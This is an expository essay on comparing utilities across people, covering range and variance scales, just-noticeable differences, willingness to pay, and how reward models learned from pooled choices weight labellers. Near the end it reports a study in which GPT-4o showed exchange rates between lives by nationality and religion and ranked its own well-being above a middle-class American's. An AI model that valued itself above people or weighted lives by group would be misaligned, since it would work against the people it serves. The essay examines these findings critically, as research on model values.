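Most defenders of the range scale appeal to fairness, but in 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued for it without doing so. He argued that if a person's welfare is only the extent to which the world satisfies their preferences, then comparing Ana's welfare with Ben's means comparing how high each stands in their own ranking. Ordinal utility lets us locate only the top and bottom of a ranking, because it has no distances between positions. Cardinal utility adds distances, but if the scale is unbounded, every position has an infinite distance above and below it, so neither person stands higher than the other.

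Utilities can be compared across people if they are measured on a bounded cardinal scale, and Hausman held that there is exactly one correct way to do this. A person's preferences are fully satisfied at the top of their ranking and not satisfied at all at the bottom, so the top must be 1 and the bottom 0 for everybody. Anyone who thinks Ana's bottom might be lower than Ben's is thinking of welfare as something other than preference satisfaction. Hausman's scale covers everything the person has conceived of, so adding an option such as midnight to a menu would not change the scale.

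Hausman nevertheless denied that the result compares welfare. Suppose Ana and Ben lead equally pleasant lives, but Ana can imagine far more wonderful ones. Her life then ranks lower on her scale, so she counts as worse off just because she has a better imagination. Hausman blamed the theory of welfare rather than the rule, and concluded that welfare cannot consist in the satisfaction of preferences. The article on normalisation replies that utilities can be scaled in other ways, such as by equalising their variance. But equalising variance fixes only the units, and answering Hausman's question of how well satisfied each person is also requires a zero point.

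### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit from psychology, the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* still defends comparisons on this basis. Modern versions use choices instead of feelings. Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest change a person detects reliably, usually 75% of the time. Most people cannot tell a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar from one with n + 1, but they can tell unsweetened coffee from sweet. Their indifference is therefore not transitive, contrary to the usual assumption about preferences.

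A person who notices only large enough differences in utility prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) exceeds a threshold δ. Counting the noticeable steps between two options gives a nearly cardinal scale without lotteries. Dividing each person's utilities by their own δ makes one step equal to 1 for everybody.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive a sum of these scaled utilities from a single axiom about how society's preferences relate to individuals'. They assume that society has a threshold of its own. Under the axiom, if only one person's goods change, society prefers the change exactly when that person does. A change just large enough for Ana to prefer it is therefore just large enough for society to prefer it. The same holds for Ben, so one step for Ana counts the same as one step for Ben. Strictly, the theorem gives a sum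 only for allocations that are whole numbers of steps apart.

Ng had reached a similar formula in 1975 from a different axiom, under which society must accept a change if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the opposite. Argenziano and Gilboa object that society would then have to accept taking a cent from someone who doesn't notice and giving it to someone who does. Their own axiom avoids this because it applies only when everyone else's goods stay exactly the same.

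The scale agrees with some common judgements, such as that an extra £1,000 matters more to a poorer person. Argenziano and Gilboa point out elsewhere that under Weber's law of perception, the number of noticeable steps grows with the logarithm of a stimulus. If this held for income, and the smallest change people noticed was 10%, a rise from £1,000 to £2,000 would be about seven steps and a rise from £10,000 to £11,000 only one.

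Counting noticeable steps also favours people with refined senses. Suppose an expert can distinguish many levels of quality between a fine wine and a poor one, and a novice can distinguish hardly any. Maximising the sum gives the fine wine to the expert, who may have acquired the taste by being rich. Argenziano and Gilboa answer that a planner should look further ahead, since the novice could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it, but this helps only novices who can learn. It also does not answer Greaves's objection to counting steps in happiness, that the number of steps may not match how much a change matters.

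### Money

Economists often measure a gain by what the person would pay for it. Adding these amounts is easy and treats a dollar as equally important whoever has it. Researchers have asked people how much they would pay to get one chatbot answer instead of another.

Peitler and Schlag show that the result of comparing people's gains depends on which good serves as money. Suppose Ana would exchange an hour of tutoring for 3 credits, and Ben would exchange a credit for 2 hours. A designer can give Ana an hour or give Ben 2 credits. Measured in credits, Ana's gain is worth 3 and Ben's 2, so Ana's is larger. Measured in hours, the same preferences make Ana's gain worth 1 and Ben's 4, so Ben's is larger.

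They also compare money with a range scale in a decision about prices. A firm charges students $20 and adults $35, and a ban on charging different prices would lead it to charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the amount by which what people would have paid exceeds what they do pay, would fall by $7,500 for students and rise by $18,750 for adults. Measured in money, the ban therefore helps consumers overall. But suppose each person's scale runs from 0 for no surplus to 1 for the surplus they would get if the price equaled the firm's cost, which is zero here. Students then fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults rise from 0.25 to 0.33. On this scale, the ban does more harm than good if there are equally many students and adults, but more good than harm if students make up less than about 29% of customers.

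The usual defence of using money as the common scale is that the adults could compensate the students and still be better off, but in practice they rarely do. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that applied economists often use monetary criteria even though their theory is utilitarian. It proposes a different normalisation, under which a transfer from a rich population to a poor one always improves welfare. This requirement builds a judgement about distribution into the scale.

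### Imagining oneself in another's place

People also compare lives by imagining living them. Arrow used the term "extended sympathy" for judgements that it is better to be one person in one situation than a different person in a different situation. Harsanyi turned such judgements into numbers by positing an impartial observer who imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The observer's preferences among these prospects satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and provide a common unit for different people's utilities.

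Suppose an observer will be Ana with probability p and Ben otherwise. At 8 a.m. Ana gets her best hour and Ben his worst, and at 5 p.m. the reverse is true. If the observer is indifferent between the two hours when p is 2/3, then two-thirds of Ana's gain from getting her best hour instead of her worst equals one-third of Ben's, so Ben's gain is twice as large as Ana's.

Another observer might be indifferent at one-half. Harsanyi expected observers to agree because people with the same biology and history would have the same preferences. He defended this assumption as the simplest hypothesis, not a tested one. Hausman thought the difficulty went deeper, because even if psychology can tell us which circumstances cause which preferences, no evidence connects a set of preferences and a state of the world to a common measure of how well satisfied the person is.

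*Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) reviews two further problems that Matthew Adler raised. First, nobody born in 1980 can really imagine being someone born in the first century BC, because the date of birth is part of who that person is. Second, a thoroughly impartial observer may not care whether they are the person with $20,000 or the one with $100,000 in the same society, even though the second person is better off. Adler proposed that the observer should rank outcomes out of sympathy for each person instead of imagining being them. That avoids both problems, but a sympathetic observer may overrule Ana's wishes for her own good. Gandjour argues that neither approach measures the strength of anyone's preferences. The observer's 2/3 is still usable, but as a measure of the observer's own view of Ana and Ben.

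### When only some comparisons are possible

Each of these methods gives an exact exchange rate between Ana's utility and Ben's, which is more precise than everyday judgement supports. Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer his question without knowing anybody's exact units.

*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) models comparisons that are possible in only some cases. It ranks combinations of a mind and a physical situation, but allows some combinations to be incomparable. When only the situation changes, the ranking must agree with that person's own. For any person in any situation, every other person must also have one possible situation ranked at least as high and another ranked at least as low. In one example, everyone has the same zero point, but units may differ by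 a factor that grows with the psychological distance between two people. One person then ranks as better off than another only if the gap in their utilities is too large for the difference in units to explain.

Rough limits on the ratio between two people's units can be enough for a decision. In the original meeting problem, noon had the highest total as long as Ben's unit was between 3/7 and 7/3 of Ana's. If the designer knows only that neither person's unit is more than twice the other's, noon is the best choice. If the ratio could be as high as four, no hour is best for every possible ratio, and the designer needs some other reason to choose.

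The gaps in the ranking may exist because nobody knows who is better off, or because there is no fact about who is better off. Pivato compares the second possibility with special relativity, in which some pairs of distant events have no definite order in time. A designer who thinks there is a fact has a reason to look for more evidence, while one who thinks there isn't has to decide without such a fact.

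One obvious rule for rough comparisons contradicts the idea that people can rank their own situations differently. The rule scores situations for health and wealth, and says that anyone who scores higher on both is better off than anyone who scores lower on both. Suppose Ana prefers (2, 1) to (1.01, 2.01) and Ben prefers (1, 2) to (2.01, 1.01). By the rule, Ana at (1.01, 2.01) is better off than Ben at (1, 2), and by her own preferences she is even better off at (2, 1). By the rule, Ben at (2.01, 1.01) is better off than Ana at (2, 1), and by his own preferences he is even better off at (1, 2). Together, these comparisons imply that Ben at (1, 2) is better off than Ben at (1, 2), which is impossible.

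### Why people would misreport

When midnight was on the menu, 5 p.m. won under the range scale. Ana wanted 8 a.m., and she can get it by claiming that midnight is no worse for her than noon. This doubles her reported gap between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so 8 a.m. wins by 2.2 to 1.975. She can also get 8 a.m. under the variance scale with the original menu of three hours. If she says that noon is halfway between her best and worst hours, her standard deviation falls, so her weight rises and 8 a.m. wins by 4.62 to 4.51.

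Both lies work because Ana's influence on the choice between two hours is the gap she reports between them, divided by a number that also comes from her report. She gains by exaggerating the gap or shrinking the divisor. AI alignment researcher Abram Demski has argued that people facing a range scale do best to pick a threshold and report 1 for everything above it and 0 for everything below. If they could not lie, they would gain by making their real preferences that extreme, which he compares to political outrage.

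Demski thinks variance normalisation is safe from such strategies if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. The argument has some force when people cannot predict others' reports, because exaggerating one preference then means understating the rest. But it fails when Ana knows the other reports, as her lie about noon shows.

People can also manipulate scales that don't rely on stated utilities. If nobody will charge them, they can overstate what they would pay. Someone who knows that the scale gives more weight to people who notice finer differences can practise telling wines apart. If an AI system infers preferences from behaviour, people have a reason to behave differently in front of it.

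### Normalised utilities as a target for AI

Demski, writing for people who work on AI alignment, compares normalisation and bargaining as ways to choose the weights in Harsanyi's theorem. If two people must split a dollar and each person's utility is proportional to the money they receive, the sum of their normalised utilities is the same for every split, while Nash welfare is highest when each gets 50 cents. But if one of them can destroy $20 belonging to the other at no cost, and would do so if they reached no deal, Nash welfare gives that person the whole dollar. A system that bargained on people's behalf would therefore reward the ability to make threats, which normalisation ignores.

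Demski also points out a difficulty with altruists. Suppose Ana's utility depends partly on whether Ben gets what he wants. A sum of their utilities then counts Ben's wishes in both terms and gives less weight to Ana's own. Whether this is unfair to her depends on whether she sees Ben's success as her own gain or as a sacrifice.

A more serious objection is that giving people an equal say includes giving them a say over what happens to others. Suppose Carla cares equally about four independent yes-or-no matters, one of which is whether the system harms her. Dan cares only that it does harm her. If every combination of answers is equally likely, avoiding the harm is worth one standard deviation to Carla, and inflicting it is worth two to Dan. The variance-normalised sum is therefore higher if the system harms her. On the range scale, the harm matters four times as much to Dan as to Carla,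 because his whole say goes to this one matter while hers is divided equally among four.

A designer could respond by not counting preferences to harm others, or by giving Carla a veto over what the system does to her. Either response may well be right, but both depend on what the preferences are about, and normalisation uses only how each person's utilities are spread.

### Measurement or moral choice

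The article on normalisation distinguishes three reasons someone might put utilities on a common scale. They might think people's utilities really do have equal ranges or variances. They might accept that these differ but equalise them for fairness, for instance to limit the influence of someone with unusually strong preferences. Or they might think there is no fact about how utilities compare and adopt the scale as a convention people can accept.

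There is little support for the claim that normalizing by range or variance measures how people's utilities actually compare. Both methods use only each person's own preferences, which are compatible with any ratio between one person's units and another's. Hausman's argument is the one serious attempt to derive a common scale from those preferences without a premise about fairness, and he took its result as a reason to give up the theory of welfare it assumed. The other two aims are moral or political, so a designer who pursues either is choosing how much say people should have.

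An experimenter can measure Ana's just-noticeable difference (jnd), the smallest difference she can detect, or her willingness to pay, and can get either wrong. The designer then makes a moral choice by treating one jnd or one dollar as equally important for everybody. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge this, and describe their axiom as "one person, one jnd". Training a reward model on pooled choices involves the same kind of moral choice, because it also compares people by treating some feature of their behaviour as a common unit.

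Pivato's approach reduces the moral choice but does not remove it. If every scale the designer finds defensible selects noon, the decision does not depend on which one is right. Where the scales disagree, as they did over 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., the designer needs a reason to pick one. Peitler and Schlag prefer the menu-based scale for bargaining, where people divide what is available, and the wider scale for public policy. They also warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any decision, which is a good reason to fix the scale before knowing which option it favours.

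## How a reward model gets cardinal numbers from choices

Every method of putting Ana's and Ben's utilities on one scale first needs a cardinal utility for each of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived cardinal utilities from choices among lotteries, but developers of language models rarely ask people to make such choices. Instead, they show Ana two responses to a prompt and ask which she prefers. A single choice shows only which response she prefers, so a reward model has to infer how much she prefers it from how consistently she chooses it.

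### Choice rates as distances

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks response y over y′ for a prompt x is

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers use the formula in reverse. They look for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, which means minimising

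−Σ ln P(chosen over rejected),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. Suppose Ana compares the same two responses 100 times and picks the first 73 times. If the reward gap is d, the loss is −73 ln P(d) − 27 ln(1 − P(d)), and its slope is 100 P(d) − 73. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so the fitted gap is ln(73/27), or about 1.

The randomness of a person's choices therefore sets the unit of a learned reward. Suppose Ana's own utilities for two responses differ by 1, and the log-odds that she picks the better one are β times that difference, where β is her choice sharpness. If β is 1, she picks the better response 73% of the time. If she is tired and β falls to 0.5, she picks it 62% of the time and the fitted gap halves, although she wants the same thing as before. If she never wavers, the loss keeps falling as the fitted gap grows, so no finite gap is best, because all the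 cardinal information comes from her inconsistency. The just-noticeable difference is also based on inconsistent choices. A difference that a person detects 75% of the time corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1.

The shape of the formula is an assumption too. Halpern and colleagues explain that it follows from one distribution of random error, and that other distributions give other formulas. In the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model, errors are normally distributed. The table shows the gap inferred under each model, as a multiple of the gap at 73%.

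| Choice rate | Bradley–Terry | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The two models are hard to tell apart where choices are uncertain. If Ana picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that she will pick A over C 88% of the time, and the model with normal errors predicts 89%. Distinguishing these predictions would take several thousand comparisons. But the models differ considerably in how much larger they make the largest gaps between options than the smaller ones.

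Developers usually have far less data than this. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain one comparison per pair of responses, so nobody observes a choice rate for any pair. The reward model has to estimate each pair's rate from people's choices on similar pairs.

### A spelling mistake and a dangerous answer

Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements to a response. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Ana would choose the improved response almost every time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two improvements similar gaps in reward.

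The less important improvement can even get the larger fitted gap. Suppose Ana picks the correctly spelled response 95% of the time but, lacking medical training, picks the accurate advice only 80% of the time. The fitted gaps are 2.9 for the spelling and 1.4 for the advice, so the reward model treats the spelling correction as more than twice as valuable. The two gaps are in different units because Ana's choice sharpness differs between the two prompts.

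Choice rates could plausibly reflect how much a choice matters to Ana if she understands the stakes and can tell the responses apart, because people may concentrate harder and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This reasoning fails when she cannot check the answer, as is often the case for someone asking a medical question.

### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't always identify the best model. Their proof needs only two prompts. Suppose a hospital and a publisher are each choosing between the two language models described earlier. Model A gets a drug dose right, model B writes a better letter, and they behave identically on all other prompts. The table shows how much each improvement is worth to the hospital and the publisher.

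| Developer | Correct dose instead of wrong | Polished letter instead of clumsy | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5 | 1 | A |
| Publisher | 1 | 5 | B |

Both developers prefer the correct dose and the polished letter, and we can suppose that they also agree about every other pair of responses to the same prompt. Any dataset of such comparisons, however large, is then identical for both, so an algorithm that uses only this dataset must return the same model to both. If it returns A, the publisher gets the worse model, and if it returns B, the hospital does. Therefore, no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can find the best available model for every possible developer.

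The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples through a DPO run and found that the loss fell overall but rose on 27 of them. Training traded off some prompts against others without any information about which mattered more.

The proof assumes that people choose without error, whereas Bradley–Terry relies on their errors. If both developers chose equally sharply on every prompt, the hospital would waver more over letters and the publisher more over doses, and their choice rates would reveal the difference. But suppose the hospital's sharpness is 0.2 for doses and 1 for letters, and the publisher's is the reverse. Sharpness times utility gap is then 1 in all four cases, so both developers pick the better response 73% of the time on both prompts. Even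 unlimited choices would not distinguish them. A reward model can recover the trade-off only by assuming that sharpness is the same for every prompt.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

A developer could avoid the problem by asking people to compare whole models, but Whitfill and Slocum note that someone might need weeks to decide between two chatbots. They propose asking for willingness to pay instead. A labeller picks the better of two responses and states the most they would pay to receive it rather than the other. If that amount is w, the reward model minimises

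Σ (r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w)².

An improvement worth $5 then counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each, even if they concern different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising this reward finds the best model if there are dollar amounts for every pair of responses and utility is linear in money.

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, who made over 25,000 such judgements for a public dataset called CardinalPrefs. The responses came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. The amounts look sensible in the two examples they print. Replacing an error message with an explanation of data structures scored 6.34, while a slightly more formal and informative account of the nuclear family scored 0.13.

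One experiment tested the theory directly. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which whole model they preferred. The labellers also made a choice and stated an amount for each prompt, and the researchers used each kind of data to choose a mixture of the two models. The mixture leaned towards the model the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases with amounts and 83.3% with choices alone. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where amounts were right in 44 and choices in 16. (Both counted as right if the labeller was indifferent.)

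This is good evidence that people's stated amounts fit their own overall judgements. It is weaker evidence about training a chatbot on thousands of prompts, because a labeller who sees three amounts can add them up before choosing a model. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

In a simulation, the researchers used an existing reward model in place of the labellers. They labelled pairs of responses with either the sign or the exact size of the reward difference, and trained the language model Mistral-7B on each type of label. Training on sizes produced a mean reward 50% higher than training on signs. It also did better after 2,000 steps than training on signs did after more than 14,000. Because these labels measured strength of preference without error, the simulation shows how much such information could help in favourable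 conditions.

The last experiment trained the same language model on the labellers' real judgements.

| Measure | Choices only | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
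| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Using amounts instead of choices hardly changed how often the model was right overall, but it was right more often on substance and less often on style, as the theory predicts. Many of these rates are close to chance, though, and both versions lost nearly every Arena-Hard comparison. The advantage of amounts also depends on the KL penalty. The table uses λ = 0.1, and at λ = 0.01 the first row becomes 50.0% for choices and 65.0% for amounts.

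Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley–Terry because the stated amounts are more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution. This is not strong evidence, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic errors when someone judges the same pair repeatedly, which implies nothing about how gaps are distributed across thousands of different pairs.

### What the amounts assume

Willingness to pay measures utility only if each dollar matters equally to the person paying. Suppose Ana has $100 and her utility from money is its square root. She would pay $19 for an improvement worth 1 unit of utility, since √100 − √81 = 1, and $75 for one worth 5 units, since √100 − √25 = 5. She would pay less than four times as much for an improvement worth five times as much to her. The distortion is slight for small sums and largest for improvements such as avoiding a dangerous dose, which the method is supposed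 to prioritise.

The labellers did not pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental research that found no major difference between stated and actual payments. If people overstate every amount by the same proportion, only the unit changes. It would be more serious if Ana overstated some kinds of improvement more than others, for instance by naming a large sum for medical accuracy because that seems the responsible answer.

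The theorem concerns the developer's preferences, but the amounts come from labellers, who might pay little for advice about a drug they do not take. The dataset also mixes amounts in money with values that some labellers gave relative to a reference improvement set at 1. On a small set of shared examples, labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation to make the five labellers' amounts comparable. They justify this on the grounds that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant changes nothing. But their theorem allows one constant for the whole function, not one for each labeller. Suppose Ana labels medical prompts, with a standard deviation of $5, and Ben labels letters, with a standard deviation of $0.50. After the division, a $10 correction to medical advice and a $1 improvement to a letter both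 count as 2, so the division removes the information the amounts were meant to add.

The problem is smaller if labellers receive similar mixtures of prompts, because the division then mainly corrects for how freely each person spends imaginary money. The division is still variance normalisation, and so a comparison between persons. The data can't show whether that comparison is right, because each training example came from only one labeller.

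### Response time

How long Ana takes to choose may also indicate the strength of her preference, and developers could easily record it. Psychologists often use drift-diffusion models to explain both choices and response times. In these models, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A larger utility gap makes evidence accumulate faster, so choices are quicker and more consistent.

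In a simple version, evidence accumulates at an average rate v, the thresholds are at 1 and −1, and the noise has unit variance. The better option wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2v)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a gap of 2v, and the average decision takes tanh(v)/v units of time. Ana picks the better option 98.2% of the time if v is 2 and 99.97% of the time if v is 4. Fifty choices would barely distinguish these rates, but the average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. Response times could therefore help where Bradley–Terry is weakest, on pairs where a person almost always makes the same choice.

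Response times would not necessarily solve the problem of the spelling mistake. Ana can spot a misspelled word at a glance, but she may need a minute to compare two accounts of a drug's side effects. If developers treat a faster choice as a stronger preference, the spelling correction will again look more important. They would also have to subtract reading time and allow for cautious people, who set themselves higher thresholds for deciding.

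### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

Researchers have applied the same statistical reasoning to choices that language models make. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes each would prefer and required the answer A or B. They put each question in both orders and fitted a version of Thurstone's model to the choice rates:

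P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is the variance of that utility. Unlike Bradley–Terry, this model allows choices about some outcomes to be noisier than choices about others.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. That shows a consistent order, which establishes only ordinal utility. Mazeika and colleagues write that the utility function for a complete and transitive ranking is unique up to a positive affine transformation, but this holds only if the ranking covers lotteries and meets the other conditions for expected utility. Without lotteries, their cardinal numbers depend on the assumption of normal errors.

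Mazeika and colleagues tested those numbers by fitting a utility to each lottery, as they did for any other outcome, and comparing it with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. This is a good test because the fitting procedure doesn't force the two to agree. The average error was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a correlation of −0.91. So in more capable models, the distances inferred from inconsistent choices come closer to those inferred from choices among lotteries.

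### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the number of lives saved in different countries. For each country they fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives, and used these curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, about ten American lives were equivalent to one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

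In principle, such rates do not require cardinal utility. If a model is indifferent between saving ten people in one country and one in another, any increasing transformation of its utilities preserves that indifference. Like the judgements of Harsanyi's impartial observer, the rates record one evaluator's ranking, not a comparison of the utilities of the people saved.

But the rates are very sensitive to how much the model responds to the number of lives. If two countries have the same slope a and their values of b differ by 0.5, the exchange rate is e^(0.5/a). A slope of 0.5 gives a rate of 2.7 to 1, and a slope of 0.2 gives 12 to 1. A mild preference between countries can therefore produce an alarming ratio if the model responds only weakly to the number of lives. The fitted curves can also extend far beyond the data. The study's chart for the well-being of named individuals includes a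 rate of 6.4 × 10²¹, while its plot of the underlying utilities covers roughly a tenth of a year to ten years of healthy life.

The wording of the question also matters, because the prompt presents both options as observations about the world and asks which implied state of the world is preferable. News that a thousand people in a rich country were saved from cholera would also suggest an outbreak there, so someone who valued all lives equally might prefer to hear the same news from a country where cholera is common. This effect should be weaker for illnesses that are common everywhere.

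In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare 11 of the countries from the earlier study on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, as in that study. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers depend largely on how researchers ask the question.

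A defender of the exchange rates could reply that the model has merely learned to give the neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright. But a preference that only breaks ties should not outweigh nine additional lives. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than estimating exchange rates, so a better test would offer a neutral answer while varying the number of lives.

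Other researchers disagree about which way forced choices distort the results. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found models' survey answers close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, while Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural effects when models could answer freely.

### How stable the fitted utilities are

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with altered wording and option labels, and in the middle of software engineering tasks. The resulting utilities correlated strongly, but doubling every utility leaves a correlation unchanged, so this doesn't rule out a change of unit. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), eight models answered 18 dilemmas in both Korean and English. Their choice rates differed between the languages by about 20 percentage points on average and were generally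 more extreme in English. A reward or utility model fitted to more extreme rates would put larger gaps between the options.

Choice rates can change even when the question stays the same. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that GPT-4o's rate of endorsing the utilitarian option in a trolley dilemma fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same prompt. If every other reply counts as a no, this is a shift of about 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

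*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examined whether fitted utilities predict anything besides further choices. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies, and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of language models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes.

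| Comparison | First version wins |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit encouragement against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could do better work, and harmful outcomes made their work worse, but their own fitted utilities had no detectable effect on its quality. This is strong evidence against treating the utilities as general motives, although effort on a writing task is only one way a preference could show. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and some of their refusals. The fitted utilities may therefore predict what a model will recommend better than how hard it will work.

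## How pooled training data weights people

Developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many people and ignore who made each one. When those people disagree, the fitting procedure determines how their preferences are combined, so it acts as a social welfare function that nobody chose. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that, in machine learning generally, a loss function used to learn from many people's preferences is also a rule for combining them, and that developers often adopt it without asking whether it is a good rule.

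### Rewards follow Borda scores

Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt, and the reward model can give each response any score. Let q(z) be the share of candidate responses that are z, and let P(y, z) be the share of people's choices between y and z that favour y, with P(y, y) set at one half. The Borda score of y, a voting score from the 18th century, is the chance that y beats a randomly drawn candidate:

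B(y) = Σ q(z) P(y, z),

where the sum runs over candidates z. Halpern and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly by this score. Write σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to every reward is zero. For r(y), the slope is a positive multiple of Σ q(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)], so at the best fit

B(y) = Σ q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

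The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |
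| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |

Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. If every pair is equally common, the fitted rewards are 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The reward model then predicts that people will choose red over blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of them prefer red.

Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. Adding green, which is nobody's first choice, reverses the result, so the fit violates Arrow's independence condition. Red comes first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. Language models tend to produce many wordings of the same answer, and each wording adds to that answer's share. The winner can therefore depend on what the model happened to generate.

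Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others reject. Critics complain that this rewards blandness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think the model should return blue because a majority ranks it first. We can't tell from the rankings alone which response has the higher total utility. If everyone's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second 0.5 and their third 0, red's total is 3.5 and blue's is 3, in the same proportion as their Borda scores. But if the three people who prefer blue value red at only 0.2, red's total falls to 2.6 and blue comes first.

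Data preparation can also change the rule. Many developers replace conflicting labels for a pair with the majority label before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority, which puts blue first.

### A mild majority and a strongly opposed minority

Researchers who study pooled training usually take average utility as the right target, often citing Harsanyi's theorem. Aouad and colleagues show how far the fit can miss it. In one version of their example, 70% of people gain 1 from a response compared with the alternative and 30% lose 4, so the average gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. If everyone's choice sharpness is 1, people in the majority choose the response 73.1% of the time and people in the minority 1.8% of the time. The pooled choice rate is

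0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

The learned reward is ln(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07. It is positive, so training makes the response more common even though it lowers average utility.

A larger loss to the minority barely changes the pooled choice rate. If they lose 400 instead of 4, the average gain is −119.3, but the choice rate is still 51.2%. People who lose 4 already reject the response 98% of the time, so their choices can show almost no stronger objection. Their choice rate is 48 percentage points from an even split, compared with 23 points for people in the majority, so each minority member shifts the pooled rate about 2.1 times as far from even as each majority member does. To outweigh a 70 to 30 majority, each would have to shift it 2.33 times as far, but even someone who never chose the response would shift it only 2.16 times as far.

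The learned reward would have the right sign if people chose less consistently. With a sharpness of 0.1, the pooled choice rate is 48.8% and the learned reward is negative. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so when people choose this inconsistently, their choice rates differ from 50% nearly in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose.

### Weighting people by the variance of their choices

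Aouad and colleagues also prove a more general result. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, that the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that everyone has the same choice sharpness. The standard fit is then proportional to a weighted average of people's utility functions. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the compared pairs, where p is the probability that the person picks the first response. Since p(1 − p) is the variance of a choice, the weight is largest for people who choose almost at random.

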